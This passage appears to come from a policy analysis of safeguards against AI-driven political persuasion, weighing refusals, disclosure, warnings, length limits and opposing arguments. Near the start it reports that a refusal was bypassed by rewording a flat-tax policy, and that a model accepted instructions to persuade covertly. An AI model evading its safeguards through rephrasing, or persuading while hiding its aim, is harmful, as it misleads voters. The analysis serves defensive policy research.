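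Companies can also train models to refuse some one-sided campaigns. GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote conspiracy theories, as described earlier, but refusals are harder to apply to ordinary politics. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr checked their 60 policies before the experiment and reported refusals on only one, a flat tax "even if it results in higher taxes for lower-income individuals". GPT-5.6 refused to argue for this in 5 of 10 trials. The researchers softened the wording to "even if some lower-income individuals may pay more tax", and the model complied in all 10.

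The safeguard therefore reacted to how a policy was phrased and allowed the same policy in milder words. On the other issues, the model accepted instructions to persuade people and hide that it was doing so. A company could instead train its models to refuse the concealment but allow open advocacy. The company would then not have to judge which policies deserve a defence, but a campaign could get around the safeguard by omitting the instruction to hide the persuasion and never mentioning its aim.

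Stricter refusals would also hurt legitimate users. A student preparing for a debate, a charity writing an appeal and a small political party without a speechwriter may all need one-sided arguments, which a rich party can pay people to write. Uneven refusals would be worse, because a model that argues more readily for one side of a policy debate influences that debate.

None of these measures works against someone who runs a model on their own computer. The developer can't monitor what the model writes there, and the user can remove its safeguards by training it further. In the levers study, a reward model made even a small Llama model as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. Newer commercial models are more persuasive, so developers can still limit access to the most persuasive ones, though probably not for long.

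Freely available models could also weaken the rules for commercial ones. When Google decides whether a release is acceptably safe, it considers what other public models can already do. Under its framework, a release counts as adding little risk if an equally persuasive model with few safeguards is available. That is sensible for a single decision, but if every company reasons this way, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

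### Shorter messages and opposing arguments

If AI persuades by providing a lot of information, a rule could limit how much it provides. The AI that had to write short messages at human speed became less persuasive but still matched the coached debaters, so AI would still be very persuasive even under a strict limit. The experiment changed both message length and speed, so it is also unclear which of them a rule should restrict.

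A limit on the number of claims would have to be very low to reduce persuasion much, since the first few claims seem to add the most. A chatbot could keep its most effective claims and drop the qualifications, which would make its argument more misleading. If the limit applied to each message, the chatbot could get around it by sending more messages.

A length limit would make answers much less useful to ordinary users. Someone who asks how a pension reform affects them may need an answer of several hundred words, including the exceptions. A limit makes more sense for unsolicited campaign texts, but those are usually short already.

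Showing people opposing arguments would add information instead of removing it, and would address the selective use of true facts, which accuracy rules can't prevent. For example, a rule could require a campaign's chatbot to link to a case for the other side, written by the campaign's opponents or by a second model.

The evidence for this is indirect. Rebuttals worked well in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, but every participant read them. If a link to the opposing case fully cancelled a 9-point shift in people who opened it, but only one person in ten did, the average shift would still be 8.1 points. The persuader could also answer the other side's arguments in advance, and the information prompt already includes an instruction to address common misconceptions.

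Opposing arguments can do harm when the evidence is mostly on one side, because a false case can be as persuasive as a true one. A chatbot that corrected a false belief about vaccines could undo the correction if it also had to argue for that belief. A rule requiring opposing arguments would need exceptions for settled facts, and someone would have to decide which facts are settled.

### Weakening accurate arguments too

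The same kind of argument that sways a voter can correct someone's false belief, so a safeguard that makes all AI arguments less persuasive would also weaken useful ones.

Whether that trade is worth making depends on what AI is used for. Suppose 80% of AI arguments move people 11 points towards the truth and 20% move them 12 points away from it:

average movement towards the truth = 0.8 × 11 − 0.2 × 12 = 6.4 points

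A warning that halves the effect of every argument would reduce the average movement toward the truth from 6.4 points to 3.2 and leave people less well informed. If the proportions were reversed, people would move 7.4 points away from the truth on average, and the same warning would help by reducing that to 3.7.

A more selective safeguard does better in both cases. If an accuracy instruction worked here as it did on conspiracy theories, the 12-point movement away from the truth would fall to about 4.6 points, and the 11-point movement towards it would hardly change. In the first case, the average movement towards the truth would rise to about 7.9 points.

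Nobody yet knows whether disclosures and warnings are selective in this way. Orchinik and Rand tested only political questions that have reasonable arguments on both sides, and caution that warnings may work differently when an AI is correcting factual beliefs. An experiment could test for selectivity by having a model argue for either true or false conclusions, with or without a disclosure. Under the usual assumption about the spread of opinions, it would need about 1,400 people in each of the four groups to detect a disclosure that weakens false arguments by 3 points more than true ones.

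King tries to distinguish beneficial persuasion, which uses facts to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses to trick them into harmful choices. The distinction works well for King's medical example, in which one model explains the facts and another frightens someone into a bad decision. It is harder to apply to politics, because a chatbot with a hidden political aim could persuade people with accurate facts alone, and people disagree about which policies are in their interest.

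Disclosing the aim doesn't require anyone to settle that disagreement. A campaign with a good case can still make it in full, and listeners know to ask what it left out. The honest campaign loses some influence, which may be acceptable when it is seeking votes but a serious drawback when it is promoting vaccination. Regulators could require disclosure for political persuasion first and test its effects on health information before extending it.

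The table compares these safeguards, along with the accuracy instruction.

| Safeguard | Feature it acts on | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Knowledge of who is speaking | Good evidence that it barely reduces persuasion in conversation |
| Disclosure of aim and instructions | Knowledge of the persuader's purpose | Promising: one randomized experiment, effect cut by about half |
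| General warning about AI | Readiness to question the argument | Promising: two randomized experiments, but no test of lasting effects |
| Accuracy instruction | False claims | Promising for conspiracy theories, though not randomized; untested on ordinary politics |
| Persuasion tests before release and after updates | The model's overall persuasive power | Experiments can measure it; no evidence yet that testing reduces harm |
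| Refusal of one-sided campaigns | Which positions a model will argue for | Mixed: worked with one model on conspiracy theories, but rewording got around it on tax |
| Monitoring after release | Who uses the model and for what | Little evidence on how much influence it prevents |
| Limits on length and speed | Amount of information | Good evidence that strict limits weaken AI; untested as a policy |
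| Opposing arguments | Selection of facts | Indirect: immediate corrections worked when everyone read them |
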